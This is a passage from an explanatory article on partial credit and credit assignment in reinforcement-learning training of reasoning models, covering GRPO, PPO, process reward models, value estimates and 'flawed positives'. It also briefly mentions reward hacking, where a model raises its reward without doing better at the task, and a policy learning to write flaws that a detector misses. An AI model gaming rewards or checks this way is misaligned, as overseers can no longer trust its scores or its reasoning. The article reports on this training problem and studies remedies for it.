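# Partial credit for wrong answers in training reasoning models, and the risk of rewarding lucky steps

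## What does it mean to give credit to a step of reasoning?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. Developers train such models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the text of successful attempts and less likely to produce the text of failed ones. Most attempts mix good and bad steps. A failed attempt may contain pages of sound work before an error, and a successful one may contain mistakes that happened not to make the answer wrong. Credit assignment is the problem of deciding how much each step contributed to the result. Partial credit, as in a school exam, rewards the good steps of an attempt that ended in the wrong answer.

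In 1961, Marvin Minsky asked a question about machines whose every success depends on a vast number of internal decisions: "how can we assign credit for the success among the multitude of decisions?" *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) opens with his question. For reasoning models, the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) puts a typical attempt at about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) on grade-school problems and 10,000 to more than 30,000 on hard competition mathematics, yet the check on the final answer gives one number for the whole attempt.

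### Four responses to one problem

Suppose a model is asked how many integers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5. The usual method is to count the multiples of 3 (100/3, rounded down, is 33), add the multiples of 5 (100/5 is 20), and subtract the multiples of 15, which were counted twice (100/15, rounded down, is 6). The answer is 47. The model writes four responses, each attempting the whole problem in four steps.

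| Response | Step 1: multiples of 3 | Step 2: multiples of 5 | Step 3: multiples of 15 | Step 4: total | First error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33 | 20 | 6 | 33 + 20 − 6 = 49 | step 4 |
| B | 33 | 20 | 7 | 33 + 20 − 7 = 46 | step 3 |
| C | 34 | 20 | 7 | 34 + 20 − 7 = 47 | step 1 |
| D | 33 | 20 | 6 | 33 + 20 − 6 = 47 | none |

Response A makes its only error in the last sum. B rounds 100/15 up when it should round down. C rounds up throughout but still arrives at 47, because it adds one multiple of 3 too many and then subtracts one multiple of 15 too many. Every step in D is correct. The first error is the earliest invalid step in a response, and the correct prefix is all the steps before it. The correct prefix has three steps in A, two in B and none in C.

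### From a score to a change in the model

Reinforcement learning researchers call the model in training the policy and treat it as a probability distribution over what to write next. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one such training loop, in which the model wrote 16 responses to each of 32 questions per training step. Responses were marked by fixed rules. In mathematics, a program compared the number in a designated box with the known answer, and in coding, a compiler ran the model's program against test cases. A second reward, of equal weight, went to responses that kept their reasoning between the required tags. During training, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

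The step from reward to changed model is a formula called the policy gradient. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, write it in essentially this form:

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · A(sₜ, aₜ) ]

θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters and J(θ) for its average reward. The state sₜ is the problem plus everything written so far, aₜ is the next token, and π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the policy gives to that token. The term ∇ log π is the direction to change θ to make the token more likely. The advantage, A, measures how much better the token is than a baseline. The update raises the token's probability when A is positive and lowers it when A is negative. The sum runs over all tokens in a response, and the average, E, runs over many responses. Methods of credit assignment differ in the value they use for A.

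The commonest choice today is also about the simplest. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) as a cheaper alternative to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that trains a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to supply the baseline. GRPO drops the second network. It samples a group of G responses to the same problem and scores each against the others:

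Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here rᵢ is the reward of response i, and std is the standard deviation. Every token of the response receives the same advantage, Aᵢ. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the four responses above have a mean reward of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. All tokens of A and B therefore get an advantage of −1, and all tokens of C and D get +1. The three correct counts in A get the same −1 as the slip that follows them. If all four responses had been right, or all four wrong, every reward would equal the mean and the model would learn nothing about the problem from the group. The full algorithm also limits how far one update can move the policy and penalises drift from a reference model, but neither measure distinguishes good steps from bad ones. *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation*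 (Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues, 2026) describes GRPO and its variants as the mainstream approach to training reasoning models and attributes this to their simplicity and robustness.

### Outcome rewards, process reward models and value models

An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, so C and D receive the same reward. It is easy to compute because it requires no judgement about the steps, and a rule that compares two numbers gives a model little to exploit. *DeepSeek-R1* avoided trained reward models for reasoning tasks because it found them open to reward hacking in large-scale training, meaning that a model can raise its reward without doing better at the task.

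A process reward model (PRM) is a model trained to score each reasoning step. PRMs predate the current generation of reasoning models. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first broad comparison of supervising steps and supervising final answers on a natural-language task, using grade-school word problems. Annotators read model-written solutions and marked the first step with a major mistake. All steps before it counted as correct and the rest as incorrect, which gave 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions. Both kinds of supervision led to about the same rate of wrong final answers, but a low rate of faulty reasoning behind right answers required either step-level feedback or a reward model that imitated it.

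About six months later, OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Each label was positive, negative or neutral, and supervision stopped at the first incorrect step. The resulting PRM estimated the probability that each step was correct, and the researchers multiplied these probabilities to score the whole solution. When the PRM was used to choose among many candidate solutions per problem, its choice was right on 78.2% of a set of competition problems, well ahead of a model trained on final answers alone. This much-cited result is about picking from finished solutions, as Lightman and colleagues kept the model that wrote them fixed instead of training it by reinforcement learning.

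Training on step scores also requires choosing how to add them up. *DeepSeekMath* also tried a version of GRPO with step rewards, in which a PRM scores every step in the group, the scores are normalised as before, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step to the end. Suppose the normalised scores for response B were +1, +1, −1 and −1, as a perfect scorer of prefixes might give. The advantages would be 0, −1, −2 and −1. Training would make the correct count of 20 in step 2 less likely, because that step's advantage includes the negative scores of the later, faulty steps.

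A value model predicts the probability that the policy reaches the correct answer if it continues from a given point. PPO's second network is a value model. Kazemnejad and colleagues describe training it to reduce the squared difference between its prediction at each point and the reward the response eventually received, which doesn't require anyone to read the steps. A more direct method estimates the probability without a value model. It feeds the unfinished response back to the policy, samples several continuations and takes the share that end correctly, so six right answers out of eight give a value of 0.75. PRMs and value models are both learned critics, a term for any trained model that supplies step-level credit.

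### Validity, value, progress and influence

Models called "process reward models" score quite different things. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, note that a step's label may record whether the step is correct or how much it is expected to contribute to the final answer, and that a logically correct step does not necessarily make success more likely. Zhang warns more generally against combining predictive value, plausibility and causal contribution into one number called credit. At least four properties of a step are worth distinguishing.

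A step is valid if its conclusion is true or follows from the problem and the earlier steps. The last step of B is valid by this definition, since 33 + 20 − 7 is 46, even though the 7 is wrong. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses a stricter test, which B's last step fails: a step is erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what precedes it. This test is hard to apply after a mistake, because later steps inherit the error and it becomes unclear what it would mean for them to be correct. The paper therefore labels prefixes, meaning everything written up to a given point. For most purposes the choice of definition matters little, because both tests locate the first error at the same step unless a response states something true without support.

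The value of a step is the chance of reaching the right answer from it, which depends on the model that continues. A capable model may recover from a wrong step nearly every time, so the value after that step stays close to 1. For such cases, *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) tells its judge model to mark a step as incorrect if later reasoning had to repair a flaw in it, even when the response reached the right answer. Correctness and value were mixed from early on, though. Uesato and colleagues told their annotators to count a step as a major mistake if it contained incorrect information, and also if it would have to be undone before the correct solution could be reached, which is a test of where the step leads.

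It is also easy to read too much into a high or low value. Qian and colleagues took responses from two 30-billion-parameter models, cut off the last tenth of the reasoning and had the model finish it again. When the original response was short and correct and the problem was hard, the new endings were right only about 74% of the time on average. They conclude that many such responses had guessed from inconclusive reasoning. They may well be right, but one would also expect a value of 0.74 from a prefix that has no invalid steps but leaves some difficult work to do.

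Progress is the change in value that a step causes:

progress = V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

where V is the value and sₜ and sₜ₊₁ are the states before and after the step. With no reward until the end, this is the same quantity as the step's advantage. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that step rewards should measure it in preference to either correctness or value. One of their examples has a search procedure that keeps whichever partial solutions have the highest value. It retains a step that lowered the chance of success by 0.05, because the step started from a promising position, and discards one that raised the chance by 0.20 from a poorer position. Another example is a step that merely restates the question. It is valid, and for a strong model its value is high, but all of that value was there before the step. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps in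 a model's solutions to competition problems leave the chance of success almost unchanged.

A valid step can make negative progress and an invalid one positive progress, as response C shows under a few assumptions. After its first two steps, the response has the counts 34 and 20. Suppose the model never corrects earlier mistakes, always does the final sum correctly, and next writes 6 with probability 0.8 and 7 with probability 0.2. The true count of multiples of 15 is 6, but writing it leads to 34 + 20 − 6 = 48, while the false 7 leads to the right answer, 47. The value is therefore 0.2 before the third step, 0 after the valid 6 and 1 after the invalid 7, so the valid step makes progress of −0.2 and the invalid one makes progress of +0.8. These figures contain no estimation error. After the first mistake, the model needed a second one to reach the right answer.

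Influence is the effect of a step on the answer the model itself gives, right or wrong. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) calculate it the same way as progress, but with a reward of 1 when a continuation ends in the same answer as the original response. The two measures differ at step 4 of response A. After 33, 20 and 6, the model would most likely have written 47, but once it has written 49, its answer is settled. The slip therefore has a large influence on the model's answer and makes strongly negative progress. Such slips seem to be common in small models. When Du and colleagues sorted the steps of Qwen3-1.7B's wrong responses by type, the step that states the final answer was most often consequential.

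Their work also includes two steps that read almost alike. In a response to a geometry problem, the model checked for an error twice, first in the problem setup and later in the coordinates of a point. The first check did not change the probability of the model's eventual, correct answer. The second found a wrong sign and raised that probability from about 52% to about 94%.

*Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measures a step's influence by making small changes to its numbers, asking the model for its answer immediately, and recording how much its confidence in the original answer shifts. The test is run once with the preceding steps intact and once with those altered too. In one case, the earlier numbers had been changed and a correct self-check remained in the text, but the model didn't use it and gave a wrong answer, so the step was valid but had no influence. By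 this measure, more than 30% of the steps that Kimi-K2.6, a large open model, wrote on a standard set of competition problems had almost no effect. This result bears on faithfulness, the degree to which written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. The two methods can disagree about a step, because one that introduces a new approach can change the final answer of a continuation but have little effect on an answer the model must give immediately.

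### Lucky steps

A lucky step is an invalid or unsupported step that earns credit because of what followed it or how it reads. Steps 1 and 3 of response C are lucky under GRPO with an outcome reward, since each receives +1 because the response ended in 47. Steps 2 and 4 also receive +1, but they are valid. Step 3 would still be lucky under a reward for progress, earning +0.8 on the numbers assumed above. Step 3 of response B could be lucky because of how it reads. An outcome reward gives it −1, but a PRM might well accept it, since 100/15 is 6.67 and everyday rounding turns that into 7. A response that gave 47 with no working would have an unsupported step instead of an invalid one, and an outcome reward would give it full credit.

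A closely related term, "flawed positive", describes a whole response. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a response, such as C, that has a correct answer but at least one logically invalid step. Flawed positives made up 20% to 40% of the correct responses from the three models examined, as judged by another language model, Qwen3-32B. The exact share is somewhat uncertain, since *FAPO* also reports that many judge models are too strict about minor issues such as an unsimplified fraction.

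Whether a flawed positive contains a lucky step depends on the reward. In *SCOPE-RL* (2026), a judge model labels each step of every response that has a correct answer. Locally invalid reasoning carries the heaviest penalty weight, 0.40, while routine computation that is correct but adds little carries 0.05. If the judge notices that the 34 in response C is wrong, it penalizes C. Fan and colleagues also have a model assess each step, asking whether an action in a household or shopping task made progress, but the record they give it ends with a line on whether the attempt succeeded. They acknowledge that the scores are therefore not independent of the outcome. With this setup, the judge would assess the 34 already knowing that C's final answer was right.

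## What does a reward for the final answer teach about the steps?

In the counting problem, GRPO with an outcome reward gives every token of responses A and B an advantage of −1 and every token of C and D an advantage of +1. When several responses make the same choice at the same point, their advantages add up. The table treats each step as one token and shows the sums for the steps where the responses overlap or diverge.

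| Written so far | Next step | Responses | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 33 | A, B, D | −1 |
| nothing | 34 | C | +1 |
| 33 | 20 | A, B, D | −1 |
| 33, 20 | 6 | A, D | 0 |
| 33, 20 | 7 | B | −1 |
| 33, 20, 6 | 49 | A | −1 |
| 33, 20, 6 | 47 | D | +1 |

The update improves the later steps but worsens the first. After 33 and 20, it makes the false 7 less likely relative to the correct 6, and after 33, 20 and 6, it makes 49 less likely and 47 more likely. At the first step, it makes the correct 33 less likely and the false 34 more likely, because two of the three responses that began with 33 contained a later mistake, while the only response that began with 34 ended in the right answer. C's second rounding error also gets +1, and no other response in the group offsets it.

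If C had written 6 in its third step and D had made a mistake in its last sum, all four responses would have failed. The model would then have learned nothing from the group, even though A contains three correct counts and only one mistake.

### Right on average, noisy in any one group

Defenders of outcome rewards usually argue that such accidents cancel out over many samples. Suppose the model begins with 33 in 80% of its responses and with 34 in the other 20%, and that it reaches the right answer 70% of the time after 33 and 20% of the time after 34. Its overall success rate is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6. Responses that begin with 33 average 0.1 above this rate, and those that begin with 34 average 0.4 below it. With these numbers, about 45% of groups of four favour 33 over 34, and only about 7% favour 34, as the unlucky group in the table did. The rest favour neither, mostly because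 all four responses begin the same way.

The general argument is short. Among responses that pass through the same point and choose the same token, the average reward is, by definition, the value after that token:

E[r | sₜ, aₜ] = V(sₜ₊₁)

Subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the token chosen. We can therefore subtract V(sₜ), the value before the token, which leaves V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), the token's progress. So an outcome reward gives each step, on average, exactly the credit that Setlur and colleagues want a step reward to give. When rewards are 0 or 1, GRPO's group mean and standard deviation change the size of the average update for a problem but not its direction, leaving aside clipping and the division by response length that some versions apply.

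However, the argument applies only to a step's value, not its validity. Under the previous section's assumptions, the false 7 in response C made progress of +0.8, and a million more samples would only confirm that figure.

The final reward is also a noisy measure of each step's value. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps barely change the chance of success, yet each of these steps receives the full advantage of its response. Suppose a step raises the chance of success from 0.50 to 0.52. A single reward of 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it takes roughly 600 responses through that step before the error in the average reward is as small as the effect. GRPO typically samples 8 or 16 responses per problem, and few of them pass through the same step. Training still works because similar steps recur across the many problems the model sees.

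### Can totals replace step rewards?

If the fault is mostly noise, one would like to know how much extra data it costs. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, compare two kinds of recorded attempts. In one kind, every step comes with its own reward. In the other, the learner sees only the total. They convert the second kind into the first by looking for a function that assigns a reward to each step and whose totals best match the recorded ones. This function then fills in the missing step rewards, and any algorithm that needs step rewards can use the result. The conversion adds an error of at most the order of

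H^(3/2) · √( C · log(|R|/δ) / n )

where H is the number of steps, n the number of recorded attempts, |R| the number of candidate reward functions and δ the permitted probability that the bound fails. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes some action in some state and how often the policy that collected the data did. The error grows only polynomially with the number of steps, and Jia and colleagues conclude that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from steps, up to such factors. They suggest that any gap seen in practice probably comes from the algorithms.

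This result is surprising because a fitted function could apparently overrate the first step by 1, underrate the second by 1 and still match every total. The proof rules this out when many different beginnings lead to the same state and many different endings follow it. What follows a state does not depend on how the attempt got there, so an error in the endings can't cancel a different error for each beginning.

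Language models lack this feature. Their state is the whole text so far, so once two responses differ by a word, they never share a state again. Jia and colleagues concede this when they discuss preference training of language models, where coverage of single steps amounts to coverage of whole responses. Coverage can then be exponentially worse. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make each of 20 choices, it is about a million times as likely to write the whole response.

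The theorem also assumes that the step rewards add up to the outcome. If the only reward is 1 for the right answer, the true step rewards of response D are 0, 0, 0 and 1, and recording them adds no information beyond the total. An annotator who marks the first three steps of response A as valid supplies a different kind of information, which the theorem doesn't cover, so it doesn't prove that such labels are unnecessary. A second theorem in the same paper, which is closer to current practice, shows that the advantage function of any policy can serve as a step reward without changing which policy is best, whereas rewarding steps for their value alone can lead to a worse policy.

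### How penalties reach correct steps

The size of the penalty in GRPO depends on how often the model solves the problem. If a fraction p of the responses in a group are right, each right response gets an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each wrong one gets −√(p/(1 − p)). When seven out of eight responses are right, the advantages are +0.38 and −2.65. GRPO therefore heavily penalizes every token in a near miss on a problem the model usually solves, including the correct tokens.

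Other responses in the group may make up for it. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation*, study combining outcome rewards with word-by-word guidance from a teacher model. They illustrate the problem with a stylised example, not an experiment, in which two responses compute 5 × 4 = 20 and then add 3. One writes 24, and the other correctly writes 23. The wrong response's penalty lowers the probability of the correct 20, but the right response raises it by the same amount, so the two cancel. In the table above, the advantages of A and D likewise add up to 0 for the count of 6, and only the final sum, where they differ, gets a signal. Comparing responses within a group thus does assign credit to individual steps, as long as the responses share their text.

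Real responses seldom share more than their opening words. Beyond those words, how much a penalty on one passage affects another depends on how similarly the model represents them, since it computes both with the same parameters. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, measured this effect directly on three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. For each mathematics question, they sampled eight responses, kept the question if some were right and some wrong, made one GRPO update and checked how much likelier the right responses had become. They reset the model before the next question. Many right responses became only slightly likelier, and in one of the models a significant portion became less likely, although one would expect a clear rise every time.

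To find the cause, Deng and colleagues repeated the updates with all negative advantages set to zero. The right responses then gained far more, often several times as much. Under normal GRPO, the gains were smallest on questions where the wrong responses were nearly right or had the right answer in the wrong format. One question was how many odd primes are less than 30. The wrong response lists the primes correctly but stops its list of odd numbers at 27, so it misses 29 and answers 8 instead of 9. By their measure, the tokens that hurt the right responses most when penalized included "odd", "prime" and "intersection", which any correct solution would also need.

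Their remedy weakens the penalty on such tokens. It identifies them by comparing the model's internal representations of the wrong and right responses, so nobody has to judge the steps. The average score over five mathematics benchmarks rose from 41.1% to 41.9% for a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, and from 33.9% to 36.3% for a general 3-billion-parameter model. The second gain is less impressive than it looks because it comes almost entirely from two small benchmarks, on which the model answered six more questions correctly, while its scores on two larger ones fell. The measurements of likelihood are much stronger evidence than these scores, but they concern single updates from a fixed starting point, and the damage could partly average out over a full training run.

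### What wrong responses still teach

When Deng and colleagues ignored wrong responses in training the specialised model, its average score was 1.3 points lower than with ordinary GRPO, even though right responses typically gain more likelihood when nothing is penalised. The difference is small, but other work also suggests that wrong responses are useful in training. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (Feng, Jain and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments by Xinyu Zhu and others in which training only on penalties for wrong responses beat the usual methods when the model had many attempts at each problem. A penalty moves probability from a failed approach to everything else the model might have written, which keeps alternative approaches available.

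Feng and colleagues focus on groups in which every response fails. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with 16 responses per problem, every response failed in nearly 45% of groups early in training and in about 35% at the end. Ordinary GRPO uses computation on these groups, but they produce no update.

Feng and colleagues' method, LENS, gives wrong responses different rewards by penalising confident mistakes more heavily. Confidence is the typical probability that the model gave to each token of the response. Suppose all four responses in a group are wrong, with confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Their rewards are −0.25, −0.20, −0.16 and −0.13. Subtracting the mean gives advantages of about −0.07, −0.02, +0.02 and +0.06, which LENS multiplies by 0.25 so that all-wrong groups don't outweigh those with a real signal. The least confident wrong response becomes more likely.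 This makes sense as a way to explore, since the approaches the model was most likely to try have all failed.

On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the Llama model's accuracy rose from 54.1% with GRPO to 56.6% with LENS, and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's rose from 67.1% to 68.6%. Both results are averages over two runs. The gains were largest on the hardest problems, where all-wrong groups are most common. But LENS still gives one number to a whole response. If response A were the wrong response the model was most confident in, which is plausible for a response with only one slip, its three correct counts would receive the largest penalty in the group. Crediting the correct prefix would avoid this, but it requires finding the first error.

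Wrong responses also differ in how useful they are for training. In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write wrong answers that look right. They reversed the usual reward, giving the highest reward to responses with the proper format, convincing reasoning and an incorrect answer. In one of their examples, a separate model that scores the quality of solutions gave such a response 3.34, a correct solution 3.21 and an ordinary wrong response −3.13.

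Di and colleagues then used these responses in Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the chosen one more likely relative to the rejected one. The chosen responses were the model's own correct solutions. Applied to a 7-billion-parameter model that had already gone through reinforcement learning, this raised the average result on seven benchmarks by 2.03%. Across the three models in the study, it was the only way of using wrong responses that always improved on reinforcement learning alone, whereas using wrong responses collected by ordinary sampling sometimes did not.

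Deng and colleagues, by contrast, found that penalties on nearly correct responses do the most harm. Both findings can be true if near misses contain the most information but a penalty on the whole response uses it badly. When a wrong response differs from a correct one in a single step, a method can locate the mistake only by comparing the two. DPO always pairs the wrong response with a right one, while GRPO compares them only loosely, through the group average. This explanation remains a guess, because the experiments also differ in other ways. For example, the wrong responses of Di and colleagues came from a separate model, not the one being trained.

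### Right answers from wrong steps

Response C, a flawed positive, has the opposite problem because it earns the same credit as D. Ding and colleagues counted such responses in existing models and also tracked them through training. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an outcome reward and had a larger model check the reasoning. The share of responses with right answers rose steadily, but throughout training, around 30% of those responses had flawed reasoning.

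Ding and colleagues also found that flawed positives were most common on problems a model rarely solved. As training continues, the model begins to solve harder problems, and its first correct solutions to these are likely to be flawed. Its reasoning on easier problems could therefore improve while the overall share of flawed positives stays constant.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, are more optimistic. They argue that an outcome reward favours correct reasoning even though it never examines any. Let c be the share of responses with correct reasoning, α the success rate of those responses, β the success rate of responses with flawed reasoning, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group, the average advantages are:

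correct reasoning: (1 − c)(α − β)/σ

flawed reasoning: −c(α − β)/σ

As long as correct reasoning succeeds more often than flawed reasoning, responses that reason correctly have a positive average advantage and flawed ones have a negative average advantage. Suppose 30% of responses reason correctly, and 90% of these succeed, while only 30% of the flawed ones do. The overall success rate is then 48%, and the average advantages are +0.84 for correct reasoning and −0.36 for flawed reasoning. A flawed response that happens to succeed still gets +1.04, the same as a correct one that succeeds. Training discourages its mistakes only when other responses make similar mistakes and fail.

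This is the averaging argument applied to whole responses, and it has the same limit. The average covers all kinds of flawed reasoning, and some kinds reach the right answer much more often than others. In the example just given, a shortcut that was right 80% of the time would have an average advantage of +0.64, so training would reinforce it. The habit of rounding up, as in response C, is an extreme case. If the model applies it consistently, it always gives 47 on the numbers from 1 to 100, so training would never penalise it on that problem. On the numbers from 1 to 101, it gives 34 + 21 − 7 = 48, but the right answer is still 47. Preventing such habits therefore depends on training with varied problems on which they fail.

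Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption may not always hold and that training can then reinforce incorrect reasoning. Their formula also implies that training will lengthen responses if long ones succeed more often than short ones. They use this to explain why responses grew longer during the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version of DeepSeek's model trained without worked examples. Training reinforces any trait that correlates with success in this way, whether or not the trait contributes to it.

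Experiments by Wen and colleagues address a dispute about whether reinforcement learning teaches models to reason. Researchers often report Pass@K, the probability that at least one of K responses has the right answer. Trained models do better than their original versions when K is small, but the original model often catches up as K grows. Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the original model's correct answers at large K were lucky, so they introduced CoT-Pass@K, which counts a response only if both its answer and its chain of thought (CoT), the written reasoning, are correct. An 8-billion-parameter model judged each response several times. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, a trained 32-billion-parameter model kept a clear lead over its original version by this measure, even with 1,024 attempts. The difference was less apparent on two easier benchmarks, and training brought no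 improvement on a third, which contains many physics problems.

They also repeated the training to see when this change occurs. Among responses with right answers, the share with correct reasoning rose from the first training steps and kept rising, on easy and hard problems alike. The judge model was not used in training, so the policy could not learn to produce whatever the judge would accept. But the reasoning improved slowly. After 180 training steps, the model answered most of the easier questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of those responses still contained flawed reasoning. On the harder questions, right answers increased faster than correct reasoning did.

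So Wen and colleagues observed an improvement where Ding and colleagues found almost none. The studies used models of different sizes (32 billion parameters against 7 billion), different judges and different instructions for those judges. Wen and colleagues also calculated the share for each question, then averaged over questions, which may make their result less sensitive to a shift towards harder problems. One or two training runs are too few to treat either trend as general. In both studies, many flawed positives remained when training ended. Neither study tested whether the written steps, correct or not, produced the answer.

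In a first trial, Ding and colleagues also gave flawed positives the same −1 reward as wrong answers. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME improved more slowly than with ordinary training at first, but later became significantly higher. They argue that a weak model has few fully correct responses to learn from, so rewarding flawed ones at least leads it towards the right answers, but that this holds the model back once it can solve the problems properly.

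FAPO, the method they built on this finding, gives 1 to a valid response with the right answer, 0 to a flawed positive and −1 to a wrong answer. For the four responses to the counting problem, the rewards are −1, −1, 0 and 1, and the advantages are about −0.90, −0.90, +0.30 and +1.51. Training still reinforces C, but much less than D. If B had been fully correct, the mean reward would have risen above 0, and C's advantage would have been about −0.30. A flawed positive's advantage turns negative as soon as valid responses outnumber wrong ones, so nobody has to decide when the model no longer needs shortcuts.

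In training runs with models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, FAPO produced fewer flawed positives and higher accuracy on two AIME competitions and a set of graduate-level science questions. It also avoided the decline that ordinary training showed in its later stages. The fall in flawed positives may be overstated, because the policy trained against a model that detects them and might have learned to write flaws that such models miss. However, a manual check by Ding and colleagues also found an improvement. The higher accuracy is harder to attribute to undetected flaws, because those benchmarks score only the final answer.

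## Does a step's chance of leading to success show that it is right?

An outcome reward credits each step for its progress only on average over many responses. Estimating the chance of success before and after each step makes it possible to assign credit within a single response, even one that failed. This requires only a known answer, so it costs much less than paying people to read the working. Developers have also used these estimates to label steps as correct or incorrect, which is harder to justify.

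### Counting successful completions

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate this, they had a model, the completer, finish the response several times from that step. A soft label is the share of these completions that reach the right answer. A hard label is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise. They labelled about 440,000 solutions, using eight completions per step from a 7-billion-parameter completer, and trained a PRM on the hard labels.

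They then used this PRM to reward every step in PPO training. Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on grade-school problems and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. PPO with a reward model that scored only whole solutions reached 81.8% and 31.3%, so scoring the steps added about two points on each test.

Running eight completions for each step of a ten-step response takes 80 completions, which is a lot of compute. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) describes OmegaPRM, a method that uses less compute by looking only for the first error. It runs completions from the middle of the response, then moves to later steps if any of them succeeds and to earlier steps if none does. In one example, three rounds of completions located the error at the seventh step. OmegaPRM also stores its completions so that later searches can start from them.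 The search is reliable only if every completion that starts after the first error fails, which is not true of a model that repairs its mistakes.

Kazemnejad and colleagues use completions without training a PRM. In their method, VinePPO, the current policy writes nine completions from the end of each step, and their average reward is the estimated value, V̂. The advantage of a step is then

Â(sₜ, aₜ) = r(sₜ, aₜ) + V̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ)

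where r is zero until the final answer. Every token in the step receives this advantage. The estimate is right on average however few completions there are, but it is noisier with fewer.

One of their examples shows how this distributes credit in a failed response. The problem gives f(x) = 2x − 3 and g(f(x)) = 5 − 4x and asks for g(4). The solver needs to find the x for which f(x) = 4, but the response set out to find f(4) and ended with the wrong answer, −15. The step that set out to find f(4) received an advantage of −0.6, and all the others received 0.

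In another example, a response correctly combined (4 + 3c)/7 and 2 into a single fraction, yet one routine step received −0.3 and the next +0.4. Kazemnejad and colleagues note that neither step was meaningfully wrong or insightful. A single low estimate at the point between the two steps would produce this pattern, because it would lower the first step's credit and raise the second's. With nine completions, the standard error of an estimate can be as large as 0.17, so we should expect some errors of this size. Feeding text back to a model adds further noise, according to Zhang, because it does not restore the exact internal state the model had while writing. The survey recommends repeating identical branches to measure how much the estimates vary for this reason.

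### What a value network misses

PPO avoids the cost of completions by training a value network alongside the policy. Its advantage formula combines the network's predictions at successive points:

δₜ = rₜ + V̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ)

Âₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

λ ranges from 0 to 1. When λ is 0, the advantage is the predicted progress of the current step alone. When λ is 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the final reward minus V̂(sₜ). Kazemnejad and colleagues found that λ = 1 worked best for PPO in their experiments.

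This choice affects partial credit. In response A to the counting problem, suppose the true value is 0.60 at the start, 0.70 after the correct 33, 0.75 after 20, 0.95 after 6 and 0 after the mistaken total of 49. The table is calculated as if PPO and VinePPO both estimated these values without error.

| Step of response A | GRPO | PPO with λ = 1 | VinePPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | −1 | −0.60 | +0.10 |
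| 20 | −1 | −0.70 | +0.05 |
| 6 | −1 | −0.75 | +0.20 |
| 49 | −1 | −0.95 | −0.95 |

Even with a perfect value network, PPO at this setting penalises every step of a failed response, while VinePPO gives the three correct counts positive credit. The two methods give the same credit on average over many responses, but PPO relies on other responses to cancel the penalty on the correct steps.

Real value networks can rank steps poorly. To test them, Kazemnejad and colleagues took the success rate over 256 completions as the true value. They sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the network gave the highest prediction to the best one. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time, and for most of the training of a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH, the value network did hardly better. VinePPO's estimates identified the best step with high accuracy, so the candidates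 did differ in value.

The networks scored well on the usual measure, with predictions that accounted for 70% to 90% of the variation in the true values. But a network can probably achieve this by telling easy problems from hard ones, which doesn't help it compare two steps in the same problem. The errors also grew towards the end of a response. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that early steps resemble the training data closely enough for the network to rely on memorization, while later steps are more varied.

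In training, VinePPO was more accurate than PPO and GRPO on both MATH and grade-school problems. On MATH, the 7-billion-parameter model trained with VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy after 2.8 times fewer updates and in about two thirds of the time, although each update took nearly twice as long. Kazemnejad and colleagues attribute the improvement to better values, which they describe as the only difference between VinePPO and PPO. But the two methods also combine the values differently, as the table shows, which may account for part of the improvement.

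### Progress under another model

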